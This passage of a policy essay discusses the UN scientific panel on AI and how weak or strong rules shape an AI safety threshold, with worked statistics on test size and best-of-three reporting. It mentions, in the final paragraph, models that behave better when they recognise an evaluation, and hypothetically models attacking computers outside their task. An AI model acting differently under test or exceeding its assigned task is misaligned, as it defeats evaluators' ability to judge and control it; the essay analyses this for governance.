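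The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers a partial model. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

That last rule limits any one company to 5% of the panel, but it does not limit the total number of members with industry ties, and the rules do not bar company employees. Disclosure would help outsiders only if the UN published it. Because the panel assesses research and does not set standards, a developer with an ally on the panel could more easily influence which risks receive attention than what rules require.

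### How a threshold could change on its way through

Suppose a government proposes requiring developers to restrict any model that attacks computers outside its assigned task in more than 5% of simulated runs. The table shows how two versions of the body would handle the proposal.

| Stage | Weak rules | Strong rules |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Developers' association submits a finished text | Public testing institutes write it |
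| Test design | Company experts vote on the number of runs | Companies give evidence, and the institutes decide |
| Comments | Governments pass on companies' requests as their own | Governments publish each request and its author's employer |
| Approval | Delegates need not name their employers | Regulators only |
| Testing | Developer tests its own model and reports one result | Two governments test it and report every result |

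A technical detail such as the number of runs could decide the outcome. A model that makes such attacks in 7% of runs on average ought to fail. In a test of 20 runs, it would pass if it made no more than one attack, which would happen about 59% of the time if the runs were independent. If the developer could take the test three times and report the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 93%. In a single test of 500 runs, the chance would be about 4%. An engineer might recommend 20 runs to save money, without intending to weaken the rule.

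Strong rules would still leave the developer some influence. It could argue at a hearing that 5% is too strict, or persuade its home government to say so. Its model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Evaluators inside the company could look for this effect during training, but an institute that received only the finished model might mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour everywhere.
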